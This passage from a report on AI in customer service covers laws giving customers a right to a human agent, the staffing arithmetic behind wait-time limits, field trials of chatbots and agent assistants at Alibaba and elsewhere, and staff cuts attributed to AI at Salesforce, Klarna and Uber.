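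The European Union has no general right to a human agent, but it has one for financial services sold at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, consumers dealing with a bank or insurer that uses online tools such as chatbots can ask for a human before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. In October 2025, the Dutch consumer and data protection authorities jointly called for customers always to be able to speak to an employee, and for European rules on chatbot design.

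In the United States, federal efforts have not yet produced a law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes a bill that two US senators proposed in 2025. The bill would require call centres to tell customers immediately where an agent is located, or that the agent is an AI, and to transfer them to an American call centre on request.

Such a law would affect costs very differently from California's. A firm that now pays $2 per request for offshore agents might pay $6 for each customer who asked for a transfer. At the earlier costs of $0.50 per chatbot attempt and $1 per failure, the chatbot would have to resolve only 21% of those requests to break even, down from 50%. The bill would therefore make a good chatbot more valuable to the firm, although every customer would have the right to refuse it.

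### How a maximum wait becomes a minimum staff

A limit on waiting obliges a firm to have enough agents for the requests that reach them. Suppose 1,000 requests an hour reach a firm's agents and each takes six minutes, which would keep 100 agents constantly busy. The Erlang C formula gives the number needed to answer 95% of requests in time:

| Maximum wait | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 102 |
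| 5 minutes | 104 |
| 3 minutes | 105 |

In a team this large, cutting the limit from 15 minutes to three minutes takes only three more agents. A firm that employed 110 agents, following the square-root rule, would comply easily. The limit mainly affects firms with too few agents for their workload. With 90 agents, the line would grow until enough customers hung up. The firm would break a 15-minute limit if most of them waited 20 minutes before hanging up, but if they gave up after ten, it could meet the limit while leaving about a tenth of its requests unanswered. A regulator should therefore also look at how many customers give up.

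Busy periods are harder to staff. Suppose 200 people an hour ask for an agent in the first two hours of the day and 50 an hour in the next eight. Answering 95% of the early requests within 15 minutes takes about 22 agents. If the firm can book calls for later, nine agents can handle all the requests by the end of the day. California's appointment option therefore lets a firm staff for the day's total work instead of its busiest hour. A scheduled call is less useful to someone whose flight leaves that afternoon, and anyone who misses the call may have to start again.

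### What happens to chatbot-only service

A right to a human adds the most work for human agents at firms whose chatbots work well. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 requests a day, sends them all to a chatbot first and passes only the failures to a human. The table shows how many requests would reach a human if a new law led 20% of customers to ask for a human at once. That is close to the share who say in surveys that they would want a person even if a chatbot could help.

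| Chatbot's success rate | Requests to humans before the law | Requests to humans after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 600 |
| 70% | 300 | 440 |
| 90% | 100 | 280 |

The firm with the weak chatbot needs about a fifth more human work, while the firm with the excellent one needs nearly three times as much. The chatbot would have resolved all the extra requests, so giving them to highly paid experts would be wasteful. A large firm that planned to have no front-line agents may have to hire some, even if it would earn more with a chatbot alone.

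The firm can reduce this cost by giving customers a reason to try the chatbot. California's text doesn't seem to prevent it from making customers who go straight to an agent wait ten minutes while connecting others immediately after the chatbot fails, which is a form of the priority that Kagan and colleagues recommend. In the first example, where the chatbot resolves half of all requests, going straight to an agent would then take 16 minutes, and trying the chatbot first would take an average of seven. Nearly all customers who cared only about time would choose the chatbot, so the firm would get most of the benefit of requiring it. Customers who knew that the chatbot couldn't help could still skip it by waiting the ten minutes.

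Suppliers have already started to adapt. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers to humans into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. A firm that hands a customer over therefore pays only for the human agent.

### The arguments over the California law

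A union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored the bill. In the Senate committee's analysis, a coalition of unions argues that chatbots get stuck in loops and make people miss hours of work, and that someone who can't reach a pharmacist may be harmed. Unions are also concerned that unregulated chatbots could displace workers, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Having jobs at stake doesn't make their complaints about chatbots wrong, but a law that protects jobs isn't necessarily the cheapest way to solve customers' problems.

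Business groups expected the law to raise costs and prices. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned in June of significant compliance costs and possibly worse service. As a rough guide to the scale, the firm with the 90% chatbot in the example would spend $1,080 a day on 180 extra requests at $6 each and save $100 on chatbot attempts. The law would therefore cost it about $1 per customer contact. If the firm passed on the whole amount, someone who contacts it twice a year would pay $2 more. Most businesses could afford that, although it would more than double what this firm spends on agents.

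Internet Works, an industry group, objected that offering a chatbot to even a few users could force a company to provide human support for everyone, including users of free services, and that companies might then drop the chatbot and offer only help pages. It also argued that phone calls can be less secure than online tools for verifying a customer's identity. The final law largely meets these objections. It excludes free services and doesn't require a phone line from companies that had none, as long as customers can promptly reach an agent some other way. The Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) opposed covering services for other businesses. The final text exempts lines reserved for business customers and defines a customer as a natural person.

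The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the original five-minute limit as too rigid. A large firm with steady demand would have needed only about two more agents per hundred to meet that limit than to meet the present limit. The criticism was much stronger for a firm with sharp peaks in demand and no option to book appointments.

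Time limits might also make agents hurry. In an earlier letter, CalChamber argued that this would lead to mistakes, stress and weaker data security. The law limits only how long customers wait, so a firm can comply by hiring enough people. But a short-staffed manager can also meet the limit by ending calls early, and customers whose problems remain will call again. Each new call restarts the 15-minute limit, so the firm could meet it every time and never pay the refund.

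## Field experiments with AI in customer service

Field experiments can measure three inputs that the models require: how often a chatbot succeeds, how long the remaining requests take and what customers think of the service. In these experiments, a firm gives an AI to randomly chosen workers or customers and compares them with the rest. Alibaba's two trials on Taobao used this method.

### An AI that runs the chat itself

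In August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen Taobao service workers an AI that could run chats by itself while they supervised. Another 345 workers continued without it. Wang and colleagues, who published the results in May 2026, compared how each group's work changed from the two weeks before the trial to the 17 days of the trial. Their data cover 680,676 chats.

Only 5.8% of the chats were standardised enough for the AI. Of the chats it handled, it completed 35% without a human. At those rates, if every worker had the AI, it would complete about 20 of every 1,000 chats without a human.

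| | Chat duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 3.2% shorter | no clear change | no clear change |
| Chats eligible for the AI | 16.8% shorter | no clear change | 0.412 lower |
| Chats left to humans | 1.8% shorter | no clear change | 0.091 higher |

Repeat contacts may have risen for the eligible chats, although the daily analysis showed no clear change. In that analysis, Wang and colleagues estimated a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points either way. When they repeated the analysis by the hour, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

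The AI's success depended heavily on the type of request. The paper's breakdown by subject implies that the AI finished 46% of payment chats without a human agent, 25% of chats about promotions and 8% of those about after-sales problems. More than half of the eligible chats were about payments, which make up only about 7% of all Taobao chats. Nearly half of all Taobao chats are about after-sales problems, so the 35% average is a poor guide to how well this system would have handled the chats that weren't eligible.

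It's also hard to say how much work the AI saved. The number of message rounds is a better guide than chat duration, which measures the customer's time, because a worker typically had about three chats open at once. Workers who took over from the AI exchanged about five and a half rounds with the customer. Averaged over all the AI's chats, including those it finished alone, that is 3.5 rounds per chat, about half of the 7.2 in an average Taobao chat. Halving the work on the AI's 5.8% of chats would save about 3% of the total. The true saving is probably smaller, because standardised chats may need fewer rounds anyway and the workers also spent time supervising.

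### What happened when humans took over

Two programs could pass an AI chat to the supervisor. One checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation), and the other for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service (an emotional escalation).

To study the different kinds of escalation, Wang and colleagues paired each AI chat with a similar one that a worker without the AI had handled, because Alibaba couldn't randomly assign how a chat would turn out. They matched the chats on subject, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message.

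| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | no clear change | 0.858 lower |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.524 lower |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.928 lower |

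(The paper gives 64.6% for the first duration, because it reads the results of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. That works for small changes but not for large ones, so this table uses the exact conversion. The same correction turns the 16.8% for all eligible chats into 15.5%.)

After technical escalations, customers were as satisfied as if a human had served them from the start, though they spent longer. In one example, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that nothing was wrong. A worker took over, found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the claim, and refunded the rest.

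Customers gave emotional escalations the lowest ratings, but these chats were rare. If customers rated all four kinds of chat equally often, about two thirds of the total loss in ratings came from chats that the AI finished alone. Customers in those chats spent about half as long in the chat as customers of human workers and came back no more often, but they rated the service almost a point lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication. The bias against bots that Castelo and colleagues found could also explain it, if customers realised they were talking to software.

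The matched comparisons are less reliable than the randomised ones, because no one can tell from a customer's first message how the chat will go. All the chats with an emotional escalation had started to go badly, while the human chats paired with them include many that went well, so the table probably overstates the damage the AI did in those chats. The chats that the AI finished alone were probably the easiest, which biases the comparison in the AI's favour and makes their low ratings more striking.

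### Why late takeovers fail

The averages in the paper imply that customers had about seven rounds of conversation with the AI before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one.

Workers also did less after an emotional escalation, sending 8.9 messages on average compared with 10.0 after a technical one. Wang and colleagues used a language model to grade the workers' messages. It rated workers as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 58% of technical ones. Their solutions scored slightly lower in emotional escalations, but their empathy scored the same. The researchers suggest that workers made less effort because they saw little hope of rescuing these chats, a response psychologists call learned helplessness.

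These differences in effort are fairly small, and some may have a simpler cause. A worker who takes over late may have fewer questions to ask, because the customer has already explained the problem to the AI. A customer who has been angry for several minutes may also give a low rating whatever the worker does.

Supervisors who took over on their own judgement did so earlier, and their chats went better. This suggests that firms should step in sooner, but the supervisors may have picked chats they knew how to fix. Alibaba could test this by randomly varying how much frustration triggers an alert. The escalation models discussed earlier balance the risk of a wrong answer against the human's time, and would also need to account for customers getting angrier with each round.

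### Better service in the chats left to humans

Workers with the AI got slightly higher ratings in the chats where the AI wasn't used. They switched away from these chats a little less often and spent six fewer seconds on other chats in the meantime. An average chat has about 213 seconds of such interruptions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI freed some of the workers' attention for the requests that needed it most.

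Pay may also have contributed. The paper mentions a quality bonus for chats left to humans, but describes pay for eligible chats as depending only on their number. If ratings on eligible chats didn't affect pay, workers had good reason to concentrate on the chats left to humans.

The small gain on 94% of chats outweighed the large loss on the other 6%. Together they imply a rise of about 0.06 in the average rating, close to the 0.055 that Wang and colleagues measured but couldn't distinguish from zero. If both effects stayed the same as the AI took on more types of request, the AI would lower the average rating once more than 18% of chats were eligible.

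A firm could instead employ people who only supervise the AI. They might notice customers' frustration sooner, but the firm would lose the improvement in other chats, and the supervisors would spend all day with customers the AI had annoyed.

The trial tests replacing human agents with AI only on a small, easy part of the work, under close supervision and with a system from 2024. A newer AI would probably finish more chats, but wouldn't necessarily get better ratings for them, because customers gave low ratings to the chats that the 2024 system finished alone, even though they came back no more often than after human service.

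### An AI that helps the agent

Alibaba's other trial ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024 and included 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. Of these, 2,895 were chosen at random to get the assistant, which suggested diagnoses and replies. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper by Ni and colleagues.

Agents with access to the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Their ratings rose by 0.042 points. The share of customers who came back within three days didn't change, and the trial was large enough to keep the margin of error to about 0.4 percentage points.

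These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues also estimated the effect of using the assistant, rather than just having access to it. Weaker agents used the suggestions more, so comparing chats with and without them would have been misleading. The researchers therefore divided the effect of having access by the increase in use that access caused. They estimated that, for agents who use the assistant when given access, going from no use to use in every chat would make problem identification 27.6% faster, chats 4.1% shorter and ratings 0.184 points higher, still with no change in repeat contacts.

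An earlier example in this report assumed that an assistant would cut handling time by 20%, from five minutes to four. Alibaba's assistant reduced it by much less. It helped agents with the opening of the chat, but they still had to do the rest, which could include contacting the seller or getting approval for a refund. It also gave them no new powers, so they still couldn't give a refund that Alibaba's rules didn't allow, even if they understood the problem sooner.

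An AI assistant saved more time than Taobao's in a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which Ni and colleagues cite. It helped agents who gave technical support to businesses resolve more problems per hour, especially the less skilled agents. The support conversations were longer and more complex than those at Taobao, so the agents had more to gain from good advice.

### Gains for weak agents and losses for strong ones

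Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their ratings before the trial and estimated the effect of access on each.

| Agents by earlier rating | Time to identify the problem | Chat duration | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6.4% shorter | 5.7% shorter | 0.812 higher |
| Second | 10.4% shorter | no clear change | 0.185 higher |
| Middle | 10.9% shorter | 2.3% shorter | 0.076 higher |
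| Fourth | 7.1% shorter | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | 3.9% shorter | no clear change | 0.283 lower |

Customers of the best agents were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back within three days. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents worked. When they used it, they spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Half of their switches were to the opening stage of another chat, where work with the assistant is quickest, so they may have started on new customers before finishing with the previous ones.

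The effects on ratings may be smaller than estimated. In the lowest fifth, the average rating of agents with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the estimated effect. This implies that similar agents without the assistant didn't improve. But agents chosen for their low ratings have usually had some bad luck, and do better the following month without any help. In the highest fifth, the average fell by 0.16, while the estimated effect is a fall of 0.28. This implies that the best agents without the assistant improved, when we would expect their ratings to fall.

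Part of this could come from the two calculations weighting agents differently. The analysis also may not have fully removed regression to the mean, which would exaggerate both the gain among the lowest-ranked agents and the loss among the highest-ranked. The slower replies from the highest-ranked agents are separate evidence of a problem, since Ni and colleagues didn't sort the agents by speed.

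The trial did not directly test replacing agents. If its results hold, a firm that gives the assistant to its weaker agents will have less variation in quality among its staff, and it shouldn't make the assistant compulsory for its best agents. The best agents in the trial, however, came from a group of relative beginners. A newer assistant could be more useful to experts, especially if it carried out the steps after the diagnosis, but it could also lead them to switch between chats even more.

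### Replies that came too fast

*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) describes an older trial that suggests how a failed chatbot affects the conversation with the human who takes over. In 2021, an American meal-delivery company gave its chat agents an AI that suggested replies. Each agent got it on a random date between January and September, so those still waiting served as the comparison group.

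*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, summarises a trial of AI suggestions covering 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. With the AI, agents replied 22% faster, and their messages were more empathetic and informative. New agents gained most, and having the suggestions was worth nearly five months of experience. But when customers complained again about the same problem, such as repeated late deliveries, their mood barely improved; as at Alibaba, better replies didn't remove the cause of the complaint.

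Customers who had just dealt with a failed chatbot reacted badly to very fast replies, apparently because they suspected they were still talking to a bot. Their mood improved more when the agent took longer. At least for waits of a few seconds during a chat, this contradicts the model of Kagan and colleagues, in which extra time after a chatbot failure always makes customers less happy. However, the company randomised who had the AI, not how long each reply took, so the evidence on delays is weaker than the evidence on speed.

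Agents also used about two percentage points fewer of the AI's suggestions after a chatbot had misunderstood the customer, according to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. They may have trusted the AI less or tried to sound less like an AI. The researchers suggest telling customers that they are now talking to a person, which seems better than making them wait.

The trial also found a harmful spillover to work without AI. Agents who worked only in chat were happier once they had the assistant, but those who also answered phone calls or emails, where the company hadn't introduced it, became unhappier on the days they did so. Zhang and Narayandas think the assistant had raised these agents' expectations of the job. They measured the agents' mood, not the quality of service, so this finding doesn't contradict the higher ratings in Alibaba's human chats.

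The software dates from before ChatGPT, and its developer didn't update the model during the study. Newer assistants write better replies, so the 22% is out of date. Customers' suspicion of fast replies may also have changed. They could be more suspicious now that they know software can write like a person, but if chatbots fail less often, fewer customers will be in a bad mood when they reach an agent.

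### Voice AI in place of phone menus

*Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a natural experiment at a large telecommunications company. The researchers studied the company's own rollout of an AI that callers could speak to, which replaced its phone menus. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a human more often, but these effects didn't last. Complaints fell and stayed lower.

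Complaints fell among both new and experienced callers with simple requests, but callers with complex requests first had to learn how to use the system. A firm that tests a voice AI for only a few weeks could therefore conclude that it increases human agents' work, when the increase would soon have disappeared.

When the AI failed to recognise what callers said, more of them asked for a human and more complained. Recognition failures therefore take up agents' time and reduce customers' goodwill towards the firm. Other causes may explain part of the link, since callers who are on a noisy street or have an unusual request are more likely both to be misunderstood by the software and to need a person.

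*Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, an earlier version of the study from 2020, found longer calls and fewer complaints, but no significant rise in demand for human agents. The system is now very old, and modern speech recognition makes fewer mistakes, so the size of these effects is of little use today. The study also compared the AI with phone menus, so the fall in complaints doesn't show that callers preferred the AI to a human.

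Li and Liu (2021), in *Does Voice-based AI Improve Call Center Operational Performance?*, also found that calls got longer after a telecommunications company introduced voice AI, while the number of calls per day didn't change significantly. The second result is some evidence that an easier channel doesn't necessarily bring in more requests. Luning Liu worked on both studies, so they may not be independent.

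### Trials from 2026

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports the most informative recent trial on replacing human work. A company randomly assigned its customers to either its old chatbot, which followed set procedures for 29 types of request, or a new one built on a large language model. Each chatbot handled more than 17,500 conversations.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
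| Conversations completed automatically | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers' requests for a human, per 100 conversations | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The new chatbot cut the time that human agents spent per customer by 30.4%, while the share of conversations that needed a human fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 19.2%. If agents spent no time on the automated conversations, the ones they still handled must have taken about a third longer on average than those they handled before. (Agents' time per conversation, rather than per customer, fell by 34.1%, which implies an increase of about a quarter.) The new chatbot had evidently taken over mostly requests that humans could handle quickly.

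An automated conversation doesn't necessarily solve the customer's problem, and customers were slightly less satisfied with the new chatbot. They asked for a human as often as before, which suggests that the new system handled more requests without changing the minds of customers who wanted a human.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes another trial, from March 2026, which randomly divided 2,674 users between two versions of an assistant. The share of the assistant's replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A firm that used offers to estimate its agents' workload would have expected a much larger fall. However, the trial had too few users to reliably detect a fall of one or two percentage points in handovers.

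The digital bank Nubank reports results from five uses of AI, including card delivery and debt management, in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026). In most of them, customer satisfaction with the AI was within a few percentage points of satisfaction with expert human agents. The gap was much smaller than the one Alibaba found in 2024 for chats its AI finished alone. But Nubank was evaluating its own product, and its experts may well have handled harder requests.

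Only one of the 2026 trials randomly assigns customers to an AI or a human, and it concerns sales. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot his company makes, against the human staff of 20 websites. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who got the AI bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who got a human. Each AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as a human one.

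Javo sold as well as people did, even though it told visitors that it was an AI. In the older experiment with sales calls, chatbots that said they were bots sold less well than people. But Javo's customers had chosen to chat, and the comparison leaves out visitors who closed the window after seeing that the assistant was an AI, so it may miss some aversion to AI. The trial shows that AI can match people in a real conversation at a tiny fraction of the cost, but it doesn't show that AI can do the same when customers arrive with a problem.

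### Which assumptions hold up

Alibaba's results varied by subject, which is evidence against the assumption that a chatbot has one success rate for all requests. The models that treat each type of request separately are a better guide.

Handling time also rises once a chatbot has removed the easy requests. The report's staffing example assumed that agents would take 20% longer on the remaining ones, and the trial in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* implies an even larger increase. Suppose 1,000 requests an hour reach the old chatbot in that trial, and each one it passes on takes an agent six minutes. The 367 it passes on keep 36.7 agents busy, so by the square-root rule the firm needs about 43. With the new chatbot, only 192 requests an hour reach the agents. A manager who still allowed six minutes for each would plan for 24 agents. But if the total work falls by 30.4%, as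 it did in the trial, it would keep 25.5 agents busy, so 24 could not keep up and the firm would need about 31.

The models also assume that a solved request is worth the same to the firm whoever solves it. Alibaba's results suggest that it can be worth less when an AI does the work, even if the customer doesn't come back. The break-even formula can include this. If each success by the chatbot costs the firm g in goodwill, the chatbot saves money only when

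p > (b + f) / (h + f − g).

If g is $1 and the other costs stay at $0.50 per attempt and $1 per failure, the break-even success rate rises from 21% to 25% against a $6 agent and from 50% to 75% against a $2 agent. Nobody has measured g directly. Nubank's figures suggest it may be getting smaller, and a low rating costs the firm nothing if the customer keeps buying.

None of these trials tests whether waits and customers' choices affect each other as they do in the models. In the experiments in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), for example, the same human agents take the escalated chats of customers with and without the AI. This makes the comparison fair, but if the AI frees up agents, waits get shorter for both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't show the improvement. To measure the effect on waits, a firm would have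 to switch the AI on and off for all its customers at once, perhaps on randomly chosen days.

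## Changes in staffing and profit at firms that have adopted AI

Most customer service departments now use AI, but only about a fifth have cut agents because of it. Some firms claim large savings, though their accounts rarely show how much of their profit comes from automated service.

### How far agent numbers have fallen

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, 21% of whom said their organisations had reduced human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut their workforce by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. Multiplying the two figures gives an average cut of roughly 3.5% across all the organisations surveyed.

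This calculation gives a firm with 50 agents the same weight as one with 5,000. The overall reduction would be 5.8% if the organisations that made cuts had twice as many agents on average as the others, and 2.0% if they had half as many. Because the sample is small, the true share of organisations making cuts could be from 16% to 26%, which would put the overall reduction between 2.7% and 4.3%. The calculation also leaves out organisations that hired more agents and relies on leaders' judgement of whether AI caused a cut.

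The share of firms that had cut agents because of AI had hardly changed in a year. In Gartner's (2025) survey of 321 leaders in October 2025, 20% had done so, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers. Surveys of this size could miss a rise of five percentage points but would detect a doubling. Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs* adds that 74% of organisations already used AI somewhere in customer service in autumn 2025, so only about a quarter of adopters had cut agents.

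Leaders expected much larger changes. According to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), over 80% of organisations expected to reduce agent numbers, and 91% of leaders were under pressure from executives to adopt AI.

### Hiring freezes and layoffs

Firms more often shrink their teams by not replacing people who leave. The table gives the answers from the survey of 275 leaders.

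| What the organisation has done or plans to do | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Moved agents to different roles within customer service | 71% |
| Frozen hiring | 45% |
| Moved agents to other parts of the business | 39% |
| Used forced reductions | 20% |
| Rehired people after an earlier reduction | 7% |
| Plans to rehire within 18 months | 11% |

A hiring freeze can shrink a team quickly if many people leave. If 30% of agents quit each year and the firm replaces none of them, the team is 16.7% smaller after about six months. The firm lays nobody off, but people looking for their first job in a call centre find fewer openings. The firm also can't choose who leaves, so it may lose the agents it most needs for difficult requests.

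More than twice as many leaders reported a hiring freeze as reported a staff reduction because of AI. Some of the freezes may be recent or cover only part of the team. Some leaders may also not count an unfilled job as a cut, so the 3.5% figure could understate how many jobs have disappeared.

An earlier Gartner survey also found that attrition was more common than layoffs. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* reports that 63% of service leaders were reducing front-line numbers through attrition. According to Gartner (2026), 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to make them by early 2027. In the same survey, 85% were widening their agents' duties.

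Some of the savings go towards new staff. More than half of the 275 leaders had hired specialists to support AI. For example, a firm that cut 17 of its 100 agents, at $60,000 a year each, would save $1.02 million a year. Hiring two specialists at $150,000 a year each would use up 29% of that, before the cost of the AI.

### How many firms are rehiring

If all the organisations that rehired had originally cut agents because of AI, a third of those that cut agents would already have reversed at least part of the cut. But some of the earlier cuts may have had other causes, and a firm that dismissed 100 people and rehired five would count as having rehired.

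In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. *Replacing workers with AI?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a later Gartner prediction, which covers all kinds of jobs, that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers they laid off because of AI, at a much higher cost. The first prediction counts companies rather than workers, so both could come true even if most of the jobs do not return.

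Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, warns in Gibson's article of a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, in which firms cut staff because of what they expect AI to do, then find that it can't handle the work. They have to recruit and train replacements, who lack the experience of those who left.

A firm that cuts a $60,000 job and refills it six months later saves $30,000 in wages, which may cover the severance pay and the cost of training a replacement. The larger risk is poorer service while the job is empty. If the firm handles 500 fewer requests for each missing agent and loses $100 in future profit on one in five of them, it loses $10,000 per job. Firms rarely publish such losses, so it's hard to tell how expensive these reversals have been.

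### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells the AI involved, is the most prominent example of a large cut. In *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025), chief executive Marc Benioff says the company reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". The AI and the human agents had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" customer satisfaction. HR Dive reports that the AI's conversations took place over nine months.

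Later figures don't fit the explanation this suggests, that the company cut nearly half the staff because the AI took over half the work. In an opinion piece, *AI's next act*, the consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) report that the AI handled three million conversations in just over a year and that support cases fell by 8%, or more than 170,000. This implies that there were about 2.1 million cases a year before the fall.

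| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | 9,000 | 5,000 | −44% |
| Cases per year | 2.13 million | 1.96 million | −8% |
| Cases per person per year | 236 | 391 | +66% |

The staff and case figures come from different dates, so the last row is only approximate. If each person had continued to handle 236 cases a year, Salesforce would have needed about 8,300 people, so the fall in cases explains only about 700 of the reduction of 4,000 jobs.

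The rest must have another explanation. AI may have helped the remaining staff finish cases much faster, although in Alibaba's trial an assistant saved only a little time. Salesforce may have had more support staff than it needed, moved some of the work to other teams or contractors, or counted support staff differently. Benioff was also speaking on a podcast, so he may have rounded his figures or used them loosely.

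Most of the AI's conversations probably didn't replace human work. There were three million conversations and 170,000 fewer cases, or one fewer case for every 18 conversations. Salesforce had more customers than the year before, so cases might have risen without the AI. If they would have risen by 10%, the AI prevented one case for every eight conversations. Many of the customers in the other conversations would probably have searched the help pages or never asked. The AI's answers may still have helped them, but didn't reduce the support staff's work.

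Salesforce later described the job cuts more mildly than Benioff had, saying that the support team shrank through attrition and redeployment and that hundreds of employees moved to growing parts of the business. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, redeployment accounts for less than a quarter of the reduction. Salesforce doesn't say how many of the others resigned and how many it dismissed.

By then, the AI had handled 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of questions, and customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents. The similar ratings don't show that the service was equally good, because the AI mostly answers easier questions, and customers with simple questions are more likely to be satisfied whoever answers them.

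Ferrazzi and Smith put the savings at $100 million a year. That is $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, less than half of what an American agent would cost at the $30 an hour assumed in earlier examples. The amount per job may be this low because many of the jobs were in countries with lower wages, because the $100 million is what remains after paying for the AI, or because it covers only the part of the reduction that Salesforce attributes to AI.

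### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced its AI assistant in February 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. By November 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025).

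The figure of 700 agents is plausible for that many conversations. Each agent would have had to handle almost 3,300 a month, or about 20 an hour. An agent with three chats open at once, as was typical on Taobao, would have had about nine minutes for each. But the estimate assumes that all these customers would have contacted an agent without the assistant, and it doesn't show how many got their problem solved.

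Klarna's published savings of $60 million are plausible too. They come to about $70,000 a year for each of the 853 agents if the figure is annual, or roughly $45,000 a year if it is the total since February 2024. Either could be the cost of an agent in a rich country, though it isn't clear from the published figures whether Klarna has subtracted what it spends on the AI.

The assistant's work grew by 22% in 21 months, from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853. Klarna (2026) reports that the value of purchases through its service grew by 18% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If requests had grown at that rate since the launch, the assistant would have needed to do the work of about 935 agents to keep its original share. The rising figure may therefore reflect Klarna's growth more than any improvement in the AI.

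Klarna's figure of 700 is a measure of work, but some accounts treat it as the number of people who lost their jobs. Salesforce writes that Klarna replaced 700 customer service employees in 2023, but the assistant did not exist yet. Entrepreneur reports that Klarna halved its total staff through attrition and a hiring freeze, while CX Dive says it also laid off workers. The halving includes marketing and other departments, so it doesn't show how many service agents left.

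Klarna later started recruiting people for customer service again. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that the company had "overpivoted" on AI. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a test in which Klarna recruits agents from its own customers and lets them log in when it needs them. In mid-2025, Siemiatkowski said that people would provide VIP service while AI answered the easy questions.

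This changed Klarna's plans for human agents but didn't undo the automation, since the assistant's workload kept growing. It also changed the kind of workforce Klarna has. A firm that can call in agents for a busy hour needs fewer permanent staff to keep waits short, but the agents bear more of the risk because they may get little work when few customers call.

### Uber

On 22 July 2026, Uber cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, the division that runs its customer service. This was the first time Uber had linked layoffs to AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026). Uber also told remote workers in the division to move near a hub office. If any resigned instead, the division would lose more staff for a reason unrelated to how well AI answers customers.

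The internal memo suggests that Uber cut the jobs to prepare for AI, not because AI had already taken over the work. Megha Yethadka, the head of the division, wrote that it had become "too complex and siloed" and needed to be better organised before it could make full use of AI. Ross warns against cutting jobs in advance, but removing layers of managers, as Uber did, is less risky than removing the people who answer customers.

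About six weeks later, Uber announced a 10% cut across the whole company. It said the cut was meant to simplify its operations and didn't mention AI, according to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026). The July cut to the customer service division is therefore hard to attribute to AI, because it was also 10% and the division might have shrunk by that much anyway.

Uber had about 36,600 employees at the end of June, but it doesn't publish the size of its customer service division. The July cut would have removed 300 jobs if the division had 3,000 people, or 600 if it had 6,000. Bloomberg's report gives no figures for requests handled by AI, money saved or service quality. Uber's case is good evidence that a large company now gives AI as a reason for cutting service jobs, but we can infer very little from it about how many jobs AI can replace.

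### A complaint about Verizon

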